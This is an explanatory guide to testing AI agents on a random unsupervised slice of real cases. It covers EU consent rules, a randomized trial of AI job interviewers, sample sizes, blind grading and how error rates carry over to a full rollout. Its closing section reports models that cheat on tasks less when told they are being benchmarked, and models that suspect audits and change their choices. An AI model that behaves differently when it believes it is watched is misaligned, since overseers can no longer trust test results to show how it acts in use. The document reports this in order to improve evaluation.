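The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, can require consent. It classes a system as high-risk if the system does certain jobs in areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring or policing, or if it is part of certain regulated products. *Article 60* of the Act covers real-world tests of these systems before they go on the market or into service.

The company developing the system must write a testing plan and get approval from a national regulator. No answer within 30 days generally counts as approval. The company must also register the test. The test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it once by up to six more if it notifies the regulator and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. People who are vulnerable because of age or disability need appropriate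 protection. Anyone in the test can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data.

Article 61 covers consent. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, people must agree freely before they take part, after learning what the test is for and what inconvenience it may cause. The company must also tell them how long the test will last, that they can refuse, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. There is an exception for some police tests that couldn't work if the subjects knew about them.

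These rules probably don't forbid an unsupervised slice, since people can oversee a test without approving every decision. But they restrict which actions the agent can take. For example, a hiring agent could reject an applicant only if a person could reinstate the applicant before the job was filled.

Most of the agents in the examples so far fall outside Article 60. The Act doesn't list small refunds, delivery questions or ordinary programming as high-risk uses, and it expressly leaves fraud detection out of its credit-scoring category. The article also doesn't cover finished products already on the market, so a company that buys a hiring agent and stops reviewing a tenth of its decisions isn't running an Article 60 test, though other duties may apply to it. The Act exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, but developers can't avoid the article by calling a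 real-world test research, because the exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, as shown in the marked-up text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

A developer testing a new hiring agent today seems to need consent well over a year before the main requirements for using one take effect. The amended testing rules, which now also cover AI in some regulated products, began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The main requirements for high-risk systems apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026). According to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the changes were needed partly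 because technical standards were late and national governments were slow to prepare.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, covers more kinds of agent. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes about a person without human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing an online loan application is a standard example. The article doesn't cover a wrong answer about a delivery, and it usually doesn't cover a decision about a small refund. Decisions it does cover are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review the case and can contest the decision.

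Putting a case in the slice can make Article 22 of the GDPR apply, because it removes the human reviewer. But an organization with inattentive reviewers may already be subject to it. European regulators have said that human involvement must be meaningful, and an employee who approves everything after a glance may not meet that standard.

### Applicants who hung up on the AI

If people can refuse the agent, some will, and the analyst has to decide how to treat them in the analysis. Jabarian and Henkel's trial of AI job interviewers shows how much this matters. The trial covered 67,056 eligible applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines from March to June 2025. A computer randomly assigned each application to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer, or a choice between the two.

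Recruiters still made the hiring decisions, so the trial wasn't an unsupervised slice and can't give an error rate. A university ethics board approved the study. It was what economists call a natural field experiment, in which people go through an ordinary process and generally don't know that it is part of a study. The AI told applicants at the start of each call that it was an AI and that a person would make the hiring decision, but they probably didn't know that they had been assigned to it at random.

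| | Assigned to the AI | Assigned to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 40,103 | 13,557 |
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

In about 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant ended the conversation because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical failures. Dropping these cases would make the two groups less comparable, because the human group also contains people who would have hung up on an AI, and the analyst can't identify and remove them.

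Suppose 12% of the people assigned to the AI had refused or suffered a failure, and none of them got an offer. If the analyst dropped them, the AI group's offer rate would rise from 9.73% to 11.06% (9.73 ÷ 0.88), and the AI's advantage would appear to be 27% instead of 12%.

An intention-to-treat estimate, like the one for Alibaba's chats, avoids this by keeping everyone in their assigned group. Jabarian and Henkel's main results do this. The AI group's offer rate was 1.03 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 0.56 points. This measures what happens when the firm assigns applicants to an AI interviewer, including the hang-ups and crashes, which is what the firm needs to know if it plans to do that for everyone. (It also includes the recruiters' reactions. They knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and in those cases they relied less on the interview and more on the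 language test.)

The effect on people who stay with the agent equals the intention-to-treat effect divided by the share who stay, provided that being offered the agent makes no difference to those who leave. For example, if the error rate is 4 percentage points higher in the agent's group and 80% of customers stay with the agent, the effect on those customers is 5 points. The assumption about those who leave is often doubtful. An applicant who hangs up on the AI may lose the chance of a job because they were assigned to it.

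Applicants who completed a survey were about as satisfied with AI interviews as with human ones. On a 10-point scale, their likelihood of recommending the firm averaged 8.97 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one. In the AI group, 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% in the human group. But just 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, and those who hung up on the AI may well have been among the ones who ignored the survey.

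### Letting people choose

In the third group, 78% of the applicants who made a choice picked the AI, but this doesn't measure how many prefer talking to a machine, because the AI could interview them immediately, while a recruiter had to find a time. The AI also called remote applicants who didn't answer the invitation, explained how it worked and asked them to choose.

Those who chose the AI averaged 3.14 out of 6 in language and 47.5 out of 100 in the analytical test, compared with 3.37 and 49.8 for those who chose a person. The differences are modest, but they show that a slice made up of volunteers could have a different mix of cases from the rest of the work. Suppose 78% of customers volunteer, and the agent gets 8% of their cases wrong but would get only 3% wrong for the other customers. The error rate measured in the slice would be 8%, although the rate across all customers would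 be 6.9%. Volunteers could equally have simpler cases, and the measured rate would then be too low.

Letting people choose whether they get the agent can also hurt those the choice is meant to protect. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Reshidi built from the same experiment. In the model, applicants gain from choosing their interviewer if the firm ignores which one they chose. If the firm treats the choice as evidence of ability, weaker applicants end up worse off than under random assignment, even when everyone understands how the choice is being used. These results come from a model, not from observing firms. To prevent this harm, whoever decides the case shouldn't see whether the person chose the agent. In the remote part of the trial, recruiters couldn't tell whether an applicant had chosen the AI or been assigned to it.

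### What the safeguards cost

The best time to tell people about a slice is before the random draw. Anyone who objects keeps human review and leaves the test altogether, so the groups remain comparable. If 30% of customers object, a 10% slice of 10,000 cases shrinks from 1,000 to 700, and the margin of error on a 6% error rate grows from 1.5 to about 1.8 points. The result then applies only to people who don't object, but that is enough if those who object can still opt out after the rollout.

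Asking for consent after the random draw means the study needs more cases than if people were asked before it. If 30% of the slice goes back to human review, an intention-to-treat comparison still counts those cases as part of the slice. A true difference of 4.8 percentage points in the error rate would then shrink to about 3.4, and the organization would need roughly twice as many cases to detect it with the same confidence.

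Disclosure can also change how people behave. Customers who know that nobody checked a reply may read it more carefully and report more mistakes. They may also respond less well to the agent, as in the loan-renewal experiment. An organization that will have to disclose the agent after the rollout should therefore disclose it during the test too.

Everyone in the slice should be able to reach a person quickly. When someone does, the agent's own result on that case is unknown, as with staff takeovers, but the organization can report these cases separately if the same route will exist after the rollout. It should also record how long people waited, since a button that is hard to find will keep requests low and make the agent look better than it is.

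Compensation costs little when the stakes are low. Reviewers would have caught about 48 of the 60 errors in the earlier slice of 1,000, but nobody can tell which 48, so the organization should compensate all 60 customers. At $25 each, this costs $1,500. But payments can affect what the organization is measuring. A customer who receives $25 is less likely to leave, and customers who have heard about the money will report more errors. To address this, the organization can fix mistakes immediately but hold the extra payment until it has finished measuring complaints and departures, or it can make the same offer to customers in the reviewed group.

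Excluding vulnerable people protects them during the test but leaves the agent's error rate on their cases unmeasured. Suppose the agent gets 15% of cases wrong for the most vulnerable tenth of customers, perhaps because they have trouble describing the problem, and 5% for everyone else. The overall error rate is 6%, but the rate measured in a slice that excludes them will be 5%. If the organization then extends the agent to everyone, the agent will get these customers' cases wrong at three times the measured rate. Their cases should therefore stay under human review after the rollout until there is separate evidence about them, some of which can come from shadow running. The organization may also not know who is vulnerable, and asking customers about illness or debt creates a privacy problem.

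Frequent customers need protection from repeated exposure. With a 10% draw on every case, a customer who writes in 20 times during the test has an 88% chance of landing in the slice at least once and will land there twice on average. The organization could limit each person to one unsupervised case. The chance that a customer's *k*th case enters the slice is then

$$0.1 \times 0.9^{k-1},$$

because none of the earlier cases can have been drawn. That is 10% for the first case but only 1.35% for the twentieth, so the analyst has to count a first case 10 times and a twentieth case 74 times. The estimate stays unbiased as long as earlier cases don't affect later ones, but it becomes noisier, especially if frequent customers make up much of the work.

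Limiting each person to one case also hides harm that builds up over time, such as the missed payments among the Chinese lender's borrowers. Giving the agent all of a customer's cases would reveal this harm, but those customers would bear all the risk. An organization that needs this evidence could ask a few hundred customers to accept the agent for three months in return for payment, then randomly choose half of those who agree to have their cases handled without supervision.

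## Choosing which cases are eligible and how many to sample

The surest way to protect people in a slice is to keep dangerous cases out of it. Four of the organizations described earlier drew that line in different ways:

| Organization | Cases the line let through | When outcomes appear |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese lender | Debts with at most 300 yuan left to pay, plus a random share of larger ones for a few days | Payments within days, lasting damage within a year |
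| Alibaba | Chats about standardized problems | Repeat contacts within seven days |
| Utah | Renewals of about 190 listed drugs | Some harm only after months or years |
| Stripe | Blocked payments, with a lower chance of release at higher fraud scores | Disputes within about 60 days |

Only Stripe used risk to set the chance of selection. The other three relied mainly on yes-or-no rules, which are simpler to explain and to check.

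### What makes a case eligible

A case should be eligible only if the worst plausible mistake would do little harm to either the firm or the customer. The 300-yuan limit protected the lender, but a borrower with a small debt could still lose a lot. According to Choi and colleagues, the lender reports borrowers to credit agencies once they are ninety days late and never lends to them again. These borrowers may then have to leave deposits to book hotels. If the AI fails to persuade a borrower to pay 250 yuan, the borrower may lose more than the lender does.

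Utah's drug list has a similar weakness. Doctronic's proposal, attached to its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, describes a routine refill as "a lower risk patient encounter", but the Utah Medical Licensing Board disagrees. The exclusions in Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, which also cover ADHD drugs, prevent much misuse, but they don't prevent honest mistakes with the blood thinners on the agreement's list.

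The organization also has to consider whether it could correct a mistake. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI, looks at the stakes of an agent's actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and how much freedom the agent's design gives it. The report classes access to sensitive financial data as high-stakes, and scheduling and summarizing as low-stakes. Its examples of irreversible actions are starting financial transactions, deleting data and sending messages.

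By these standards, an agent that pays $15 refunds is both high-stakes and irreversible. That is a fair warning about refund agents in general, but the categories ignore the amount. A firm that pays $15 by mistake probably won't get it back, but it can afford the loss. A customer whose refund the agent wrongly refused can still get the money later, provided somebody notices. For a slice, it is more useful to ask whether the firm can repair the harm at a small, known cost than whether it can undo the action. (Access to financial data needs its own remedy, such as showing the agent only the order in question.)

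Outcomes also have to appear soon enough to influence the next decision. A grader can check most refunds against the order record within days, though a dispute with a card company may take two months. If the worst errors in a stratum take a year to appear, the firm will probably expand the agent before it knows about them.

The firm must know every feature that determines eligibility before the random draw. It should sort refund requests by the amount the customer asks for, not the amount the agent decides to pay, because the agent's figure could be wrong. If a customer asks for $18 and then mentions another damaged item worth $40, the request stays in the stratum for small refunds, and a spending block passes it to a person.

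The firm also has to define "disputed" by something visible at the start, such as an earlier refusal on the same order. If it removed requests when customers became angry, it would remove many of the agent's failures from the sample, as takeovers probably did at Alibaba. The firm should also keep its limits private, as the lender did, or some customers will split a $90 claim into five small ones.

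### The cost of choosing only safe cases

The more a firm restricts the holdout to safe cases, the less it learns about the agent's errors on other cases. Suppose the agent gets 2% of refunds up to $20 wrong, 4% of those between $20 and $100, and 12% of larger or disputed ones. If these groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of requests, the overall error rate is 4.6%. A holdout limited to the smallest refunds would show an error rate of about 2%, and adding the middle group would raise it to about 2.75%. Both would exclude the larger or disputed refunds, where more than half of the agent's errors occur.

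Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi (2025), in *Beyond ATE*, study experiments that compare two options and can move people away from the worse one as results come in. They prove that such an experiment can't minimize both the harm to its participants and the error in its estimates for different kinds of people. Too much caution leaves little evidence about minorities and rare conditions, which may lead to worse decisions afterwards.

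They also find that a compromise does better than either extreme, a fixed randomized trial or a design meant only to limit harm. Their compromise still tries both options on every kind of person, but a firm that excludes a stratum from its slice learns nothing directly about the agent's unsupervised errors in that stratum.

The firm should still exclude the most dangerous stratum at first, but it should make the eligible strata as varied as safety allows, with different products, refund reasons, languages and days of the week. It should also include some cases that resemble the ones it hopes to give the agent next. An agent that handles $90 refunds well may still fail at $150, but its record on $90 refunds is better evidence of how it will handle $150 refunds than its record on $5 ones.

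### A holdout for a refund agent

Suppose a retailer receives 100,000 refund requests a month and employees currently approve everything its agent proposes. It could set up a slice like this:

| Stratum | Requests a month | Share sampled | Unsupervised cases | Most that could be wrongly paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: up to $20 | 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| B: over $20, up to $100 | 30,000 | 5% | 1,500 | $150,000 |
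| C: over $100, or disputed | 20,000 | None | 0 | $0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2.5% | 2,500 | $170,000 |

The $170,000 is a maximum only if the payment system enforces each stratum's limit and allows only one refund per request. Losses would reach it only if the agent wrongly paid the full limit on every request. If the agent got 2% of A and 4% of B wrong, it would make about 80 errors. At average refunds of $12 in A and $50 in B, those errors would involve about $3,240, and some would be wrongly refused refunds. The maximum also excludes harm other than misdirected refunds, such as a message that reveals another customer's address.

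The retailer can choose one request at random from every 50 that arrive in A and one from every 20 in B. This gives exactly the planned numbers and spreads them over the month, at about 83 cases a day. The retailer shouldn't just take the first 1,000 requests of the month, because requests after a holiday may differ from those two weeks later.

Any daily spending cap needs to fit this volume. If the agent paid every refund at the average amount, it would pay out about $2,900 on an ordinary day. A cap of $500 would close the slice early each day and leave out most evening requests, so the retailer might set the cap at $4,500.

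### How many cases are enough

To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the retailer needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

cases. For an error rate of 2% and a margin of half a percentage point, this is

$$n = \frac{3.84 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.005^2} \approx 3{,}000.$$

Halving the margin to a quarter of a point would take about 12,000 cases.

The figure of 3,000 cases assumes a simple random sample. The plan samples a larger share of B than of A, so each sampled A case represents more requests than each B case, and the combined estimate is slightly noisier. If the true rate were 2% in both strata, the first month's 2,500 cases would give a margin of about 0.6 points, and reaching half a point would take about 3,650 cases, or six to seven weeks. The retailer would need three months to estimate the rate in A alone to within half a point.

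Measuring severe errors takes far more cases. By the rule of three, the retailer needs about 30,000 cases without a severe error to show that such errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000. At 2,500 cases a month, collecting them would take a year, and the vendor would probably change the model in that time. If one severe error occurred, the upper limit on the severe error rate would rise from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the retailer would need about 47,000 cases.

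Even a year with no severe errors found would prove slightly less than that. The slice would contain 12,000 cases from A and 18,000 from B. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, explains that the rule also works for subgroups. Here, it gives an upper limit on the severe error rate of 1 in 4,000 for A and 1 in 6,000 for B. If all the severe errors were in A, their rate across the eligible requests could be as high as about 1 in 6,400.

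The strength of the evidence from a clean record also depends on how thoroughly someone checked for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical harms, recommends asking how thorough the detection was, how many patients a study followed, and for how long. If the retailer's graders catch only 80% of severe errors, 30,000 clean cases count as 24,000, and the upper limit on the severe error rate rises to 1 in 8,000.

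It is more practical to block most severe errors directly, for example by allowing refunds only to the card that paid for the order.

### Dividing the sample between strata

The simplest way to divide 2,500 cases is in proportion to the size of each stratum, which gives about 1,560 to A and 940 to B. Neyman allocation instead divides them in proportion to each stratum's size times the standard deviation of its outcomes, which minimizes the variance of the overall estimate for a given number of cases (*TS-Neyman*, 2026). When each case is either right or wrong, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the stratum's error rate, so a stratum with a 4% error rate gets more cases than an equally large one with a 2% error rate.

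Some cases also cost more to sample than others. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, the manual for a statistics program, gives the best allocation as

$$n_h \propto \frac{N_h S_h}{\sqrt{C_h}},$$

where $N_h$ is the size of stratum *h*, $S_h$ its standard deviation and $C_h$ the cost of one case. The cost usually means the expense of collecting data, but the retailer can use the most that one mistake could cost, which is $20 in A and $100 in B. Because of the square root, five times the possible harm reduces a stratum's share relative to the other by a factor of only about 2.2.

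The answer depends on whether the retailer wants to know the share of requests the agent gets wrong or the amount of money involved in those errors. The table uses the guesses above (2% and $12 for A, 4% and $50 for B) and assumes every refund equals its stratum's average. Under these guesses, an agent handling all the eligible requests would get 2.75% of them wrong, and the errors would involve $72,000 a month.

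| Allocation | From A | From B | Margin on the error rate | Margin on the monthly money | Most that could be wrongly paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 1,560 | 940 | ±0.64 points | ±$19,200 | $125,200 |
| Best for the error rate | 1,360 | 1,140 | ±0.63 | ±$17,600 | $141,200 |
| Best for the error rate, allowing for harm | 1,820 | 680 | ±0.68 | ±$22,400 | $104,400 |
| The plan | 1,000 | 1,500 | ±0.66 | ±$15,800 | $170,000 |

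The plan is close to 975 and 1,525, the best allocation for estimating the money while allowing for harm. Most of the money is in B, so the retailer needs the evidence there. B is also closer to the larger refunds the retailer may want to release next.

A retailer that cared only about the error rate should choose the option in the third row. Compared with the plan, it would reduce the maximum loss by almost 40% and lose only 0.02 points of precision.

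The margin of error on the error rate barely changes across the table. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a Statistics Canada article, proves that for allocations between proportional and Neyman allocation, small departures from the optimum reduce precision only slightly.

Sampling the same number of cases from every stratum can be much less accurate than proportional allocation when strata differ greatly in size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of a language model's answers to 8,000 exam questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 graded answers, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points with an equal split and 2.46 with proportional allocation. Neyman's method reduced it only slightly further, to 2.41, even though the simulation gave that method the true standard deviations.

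A real retailer has to guess them, and a bad guess can leave a stratum with too few cases. In one system described in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), the allocation rule took cases away from the group with the highest automatic scores, on the assumption that labels there would vary little. But people labeled only 77% of that group positive, so it still contributed a lot of uncertainty.

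The retailer can protect itself by setting a minimum for each stratum, perhaps 500 cases, and revising the allocation after the first month. *TS-Neyman* updates the allocation as results arrive, but monthly revisions are probably better for a slice because the retailer can tell customers their chance of selection in advance.

### Defining an error before the first case

The retailer should write down what counts as an error before the first draw, because if it decides after seeing the results, it will be tempted to excuse the awkward ones. The agent makes an error if it pays a refund the policy forbids, refuses one the policy requires, gets the amount wrong by more than a dollar, or tells the customer something false that could affect what they do next. Where the policy leaves room for judgment, either decision counts as correct.

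Severe errors, such as sending money to the wrong person or revealing another customer's data, need a separate list. Minor faults, such as a missing reference number, belong in a third category that doesn't count towards the error rate. *Improper Payments DCI*, a form on which US states describe their reviews of child-care payments, similarly calls for separate definitions of errors that caused improper payments and of administrative errors.

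Graders need to check refusals as well as payments. A retailer that audits only the refunds it paid will find overpayments but miss wrongly refused refunds, so an agent that refused everyone would appear to make no errors. In the US unemployment insurance system, states draw random samples of both paid and denied claims every week, and independent investigators check whether each decision was right, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program Information Collection Renewal* (2026).

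### Grading without knowing who handled the case

Graders who know that an AI handled a request may judge its work more harshly, or more leniently if their employer is keen on the agent. In an experiment by Silva, Khera and Schwamm, cited in Choi and colleagues' debt-collection paper, members of an editorial board read essays written by people and by AI. They couldn't tell which were which, but they gave lower marks to essays they believed an AI had written.

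The retailer should therefore mix the 2,500 unsupervised cases with, say, 1,000 that employees reviewed as usual. Taking 400 of these from A and 600 from B would keep graders from using the amounts to tell which cases were unsupervised. The retailer should also remove names, approval records and response times, since an answer sent after two seconds obviously came from a machine. One grader can judge the payment decision from the request and the order record, without seeing the reply, and another can judge the reply.

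Afterwards, graders should guess who handled each case. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding probably worked. At six minutes a case, the 3,500 cases would take 350 hours, or about a month's work for two full-time employees.

The retailer should start grading each decision after two weeks, when most complaints have arrived, and add any card disputes after 60 days. It can't use customer ratings instead, because most customers leave none, as Wang and colleagues found at Alibaba.

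A second grader should also recheck a random share of the cases, including ones the first grader marked as correct. Suppose the first grader finds 50 errors among the 2,500 unsupervised cases. The second rechecks 245 of the 2,450 supposedly correct ones and finds two more errors. Scaling up suggests that the first grader missed about 20, for a total of 70. But two is a small number, and the 95% interval for the missed errors runs from about 2 to 72. If the retailer finds more than one or two errors in this recheck, it should recheck many more cases before relying on the error rate. (The child-care form also requires states to have some cases reviewed again.)

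An AI grader would be cheaper, but it may not reduce the human work. Suppose the agent handles 97% of requests correctly, and the grader accepts 98% of the correct decisions but also 40% of the wrong ones. Although the grader is right about 97% of the time, it rejects 3.7% of decisions when only 3% are wrong.

The retailer can correct for this if it knows how often the judge accepts correct decisions and how often it accepts incorrect ones, but measuring those rates requires human grades. By a formula from Choi, Kuai and colleagues, measuring them well enough would take about 2.3 times as many human-graded cases as grading a random sample directly. In their tests, only 6 of 56 pairings of a model with an AI judge needed fewer human grades than direct grading on text questions, and none did on questions with images.

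Those tests used multiple-choice questions, and a judge that can look up the order might do better on refunds. The retailer can also use an AI judge to flag suspicious cases for graders to check again, as long as people still grade the rest.

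## Carrying the results from the slice to the full rollout

Suppose the retailer runs its slice for a month, and the graders find 12 errors in the 1,000 cases from stratum A (refunds up to $20) and 45 in the 1,500 from stratum B (over $20, up to $100). The retailer wants to know how often the agent would be wrong on all 100,000 monthly requests. Because the cases were selected randomly, it can estimate the error rate fairly precisely for the 80,000 requests in A and B, but the slice provides no evidence about the 20,000 in stratum C, which are over $100 or disputed.

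### The error rate for eligible requests

The obvious calculation is 57 errors divided by 2,500 cases, or 2.28%. This is too high, because the retailer deliberately sampled B more heavily. B supplies 60% of the slice but only 37.5% of eligible requests, and the agent makes more mistakes there. The correct method finds the rate in each stratum, multiplies it by the number of requests there, and adds up the errors:

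| Stratum | Errors in the slice | Error rate | Requests a month | Expected errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 1,000 | 1.2% | 50,000 | 600 |
| B | 45 of 1,500 | 3.0% | 30,000 | 900 |
| A and B | 57 of 2,500 | 1.88% | 80,000 | 1,500 |

The combined rate is 1,500 ÷ 80,000, or 1.88%. Inverse probability weighting gives the same answer, because each error in A stands for 50 requests and each error in B for 20. The pooled rate would have predicted 1,824 errors a month, about a fifth too many.

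For the margin of error, the analyst squares each stratum's share of eligible requests, multiplies it by the variance of that stratum's rate, and adds the results:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{0.625^2 \times \frac{0.012 \times 0.988}{1000} + 0.375^2 \times \frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{1500}} \approx 0.0027.$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 0.53 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.3% to 2.4%, or roughly 1,100 to 1,900 errors a month.

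### Adding the requests over $100

If *c* is the agent's unknown error rate in C, the rate across all requests is

$$0.5 \times 1.2\% + 0.3 \times 3.0\% + 0.2\,c = 1.5\% + 0.2\,c.$$

If nothing is known about C, *c* could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be anything from 1.5% to 21.5%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains that the width of such a range equals the share of outcomes nobody observed, here 20%. Sampling ten times as many cases from A and B wouldn't narrow the range.

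Sampling error adds about 0.4 points at each end of the range. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) handles a similar gap the same way. Where the outcome of assigning reviewers to papers can't be determined from its data, it fills in the lowest possible score, then the highest, and widens the resulting range to allow for chance.

Worst-case ranges are often too wide to settle anything. The statistician William Cochran tried them on surveys with missing answers in the 1950s and gave them up for that reason, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference*. Nobody expects the agent to get every large refund wrong. But the range is a good place to start, because anyone who wants a narrower one has to say what they are assuming:

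| Assumption about C | C's error rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 1.5% to 21.5% |
| At most three times B's rate | 0% to 9% | 1.5% to 3.3% |
| At least B's rate, at most three times it | 3% to 9% | 2.1% to 3.3% |
| Same as A and B combined | 1.88% | 1.88% |

The second row looks far more useful than the first, but the slice contributed nothing to the improvement. All of it comes from the number three. (The 3.3% is also less certain than it looks. Any error in B's measured rate now carries over to C three times as large, so with sampling error the upper end is about 4.1%.)

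B's rate is 2.5 times A's, but two strata are weak evidence that the rate would rise similarly from B to C. C also contains disputed requests, which differ from the others in more than size. The Chinese lender's AI roughly broke even on small debts and lost money on larger ones. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that conclusions become less credible as their assumptions get stronger, and he calls extending a result with untenable assumptions "wishful extrapolation".

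Working backwards from the decision may be easier. If the retailer would accept an overall error rate of 3%, it can accept any error rate in C up to 7.5%. Staff who handle large refunds every day may have a useful opinion about whether the agent is likely to be worse than that, even if they couldn't estimate its rate.

### Using the approval log for C

Employees still review every request in C, and their log can narrow the range. As with the 10,000 replies, the lower limit is the share of wrong proposals that went out unchanged, and the upper limit adds every proposal that reviewers changed. Suppose the retailer distributes C's requests at random among three teams:

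| Team | Wrong proposals sent unchanged | Proposals changed | Possible error rate of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | 3% | 4% to 7% |
| Second | 1% | 8% | 1% to 9% |
| Third | 2% | 3% | 2% to 5% |

All three teams see proposals from the same agent on the same mix of requests, so the true rate has to lie in all three ranges. Only rates from 4% to 5% do, which puts the overall rate between 2.3% and 2.5%. Manski calls this an intersection bound and illustrates it with patients treated by three clinicians. The second team's range doesn't narrow the result, even though that team catches the most errors. The lower limit comes from the team that misses the most errors, and the upper limit comes from one that makes few changes.

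The calculation assumes that every wrong proposal that went out is eventually discovered, and it ignores chance differences between the teams. It also works only for an agent that makes one proposal per request, because reviewing an early step can change the later ones. If these conditions hold, the calculation gives much better evidence about C than a guess based on B.

### What random selection can't guarantee

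Statisticians distinguish between generalizing a result to a larger population that includes the one studied and transporting it to a population at least partly outside it. Using the slice to estimate errors on this month's 80,000 eligible requests is generalizing, while applying the result to a new country would be transporting it.

Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, list the assumptions that either step needs. They write about the effects of treatments, but the same conditions apply to an agent's error rate:

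- Every relevant kind of case had some chance of selection.
- Cases inside and outside the study that share the same recorded features would turn out alike on average.
- Everyone gets the same version of the treatment.
- Cases don't affect one another, and outcomes don't depend on how large a share of cases is in the study.
- Being in the study doesn't itself change the outcome.

For this month's requests in A and B, the random draw satisfies the first two but not the other three, and a well-run slice can fail all three. As Manski points out, the strength of a randomized experiment is its credible findings about the population studied, and it has no inherent advantage when somebody applies those findings elsewhere.

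C fails the first condition. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) describes two common responses to excluded groups, both with problems. An analyst can limit the conclusion to the groups studied, which here means reporting 1.88% for A and B and leaving the question about all requests unanswered. Or the analyst can ignore the feature that caused the exclusion, which here means assuming refund size is irrelevant and applying 1.88% to all requests. The retailer's data are evidence against that assumption, since the gap between A and B is 3.2 times its standard error.

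In *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, Lu and Basu (2024) divide the population into groups that the study represented well, poorly, or not at all. They estimate the first group's result from the data, then vary their assumptions about the other two to see how much the overall result changes. C belongs to the last group, but eligible strata can also contain poorly represented customers. If 1% of requests in A are in Portuguese, the slice has about ten of them. Even if the agent handled all ten correctly, it could still be wrong on 26% of the 500 Portuguese requests that arrive every month.

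### Why the error rate may change after the rollout

The mix of requests can change even if the agent stays the same. If requests shift between strata, the retailer can easily adjust for it by reweighting the error rates. For example, if A falls to 30,000 requests and B rises to 50,000, the same two rates give a combined rate of 2.3%. A shift within a stratum is harder to spot. Suppose 10% of requests in A come without a receipt, and the agent gets 6.6% of those wrong and 0.6% of the rest, which produces the observed 1.2%. If the share without a receipt rises to 30% in January, when people return gifts, A's error rate doubles to 2.4%. The retailer can forecast this only if it recorded which requests in the slice had receipts.

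The agent may also change. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, note that models and the data they draw on get updated, and that companies revise prompts and tools while a system is in use. Before switching to a new version, the retailer can run it on the slice's 2,500 old requests without acting on the results. If the two versions decide 2,450 of them identically, their error rates on those requests can differ by at most two percentage points, and graders need to review only the 50 that differ. Rerunning old requests doesn't test how customers would respond to the new version's messages, so it shouldn't replace a new slice.

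Full volume creates problems that a small slice can't show. The slice handled about 83 requests a day, and a rollout to A and B would handle about 2,700. If the agent passes 10% of requests to a person, employees would receive 270 a day instead of eight, and customers may wait much longer for an answer. If the agent misreads a policy and gets 3% of requests wrong, the error would affect about 80 customers a day instead of two or three. Results may also change on the requests that employees still handle, as they did for the human-handled chats at Alibaba.

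Customers can learn to exploit the agent, and a test on a slice drawn case by case barely reveals this risk. Suppose the agent would pay 80% of false damage claims and employees pay 10%. During the test, only 2% of requests in A go unsupervised, so a false claim succeeds 11.4% of the time, compared with 10% before. After the rollout it succeeds 80% of the time, and customers tell each other. If false claims grow from 0.2% of A's requests to 2%, they raise A's error rate from 1.2% to about 2.6%.

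Staff can look for such weaknesses by trying to cheat the agent themselves. The retailer can also turn the agent on for every eligible request in one region for a few months, which gives customers there a reason to learn how it behaves. The result will be rough because one region is a single unit of comparison, however many requests it produces.

### An agent that knows it is in the slice

The agent itself may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a "very tentative" experiment that gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Some runs included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

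Models can also suspect a test without a hint. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how the suspicion changed the model's behavior. Closer monitoring may not solve the problem, since *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

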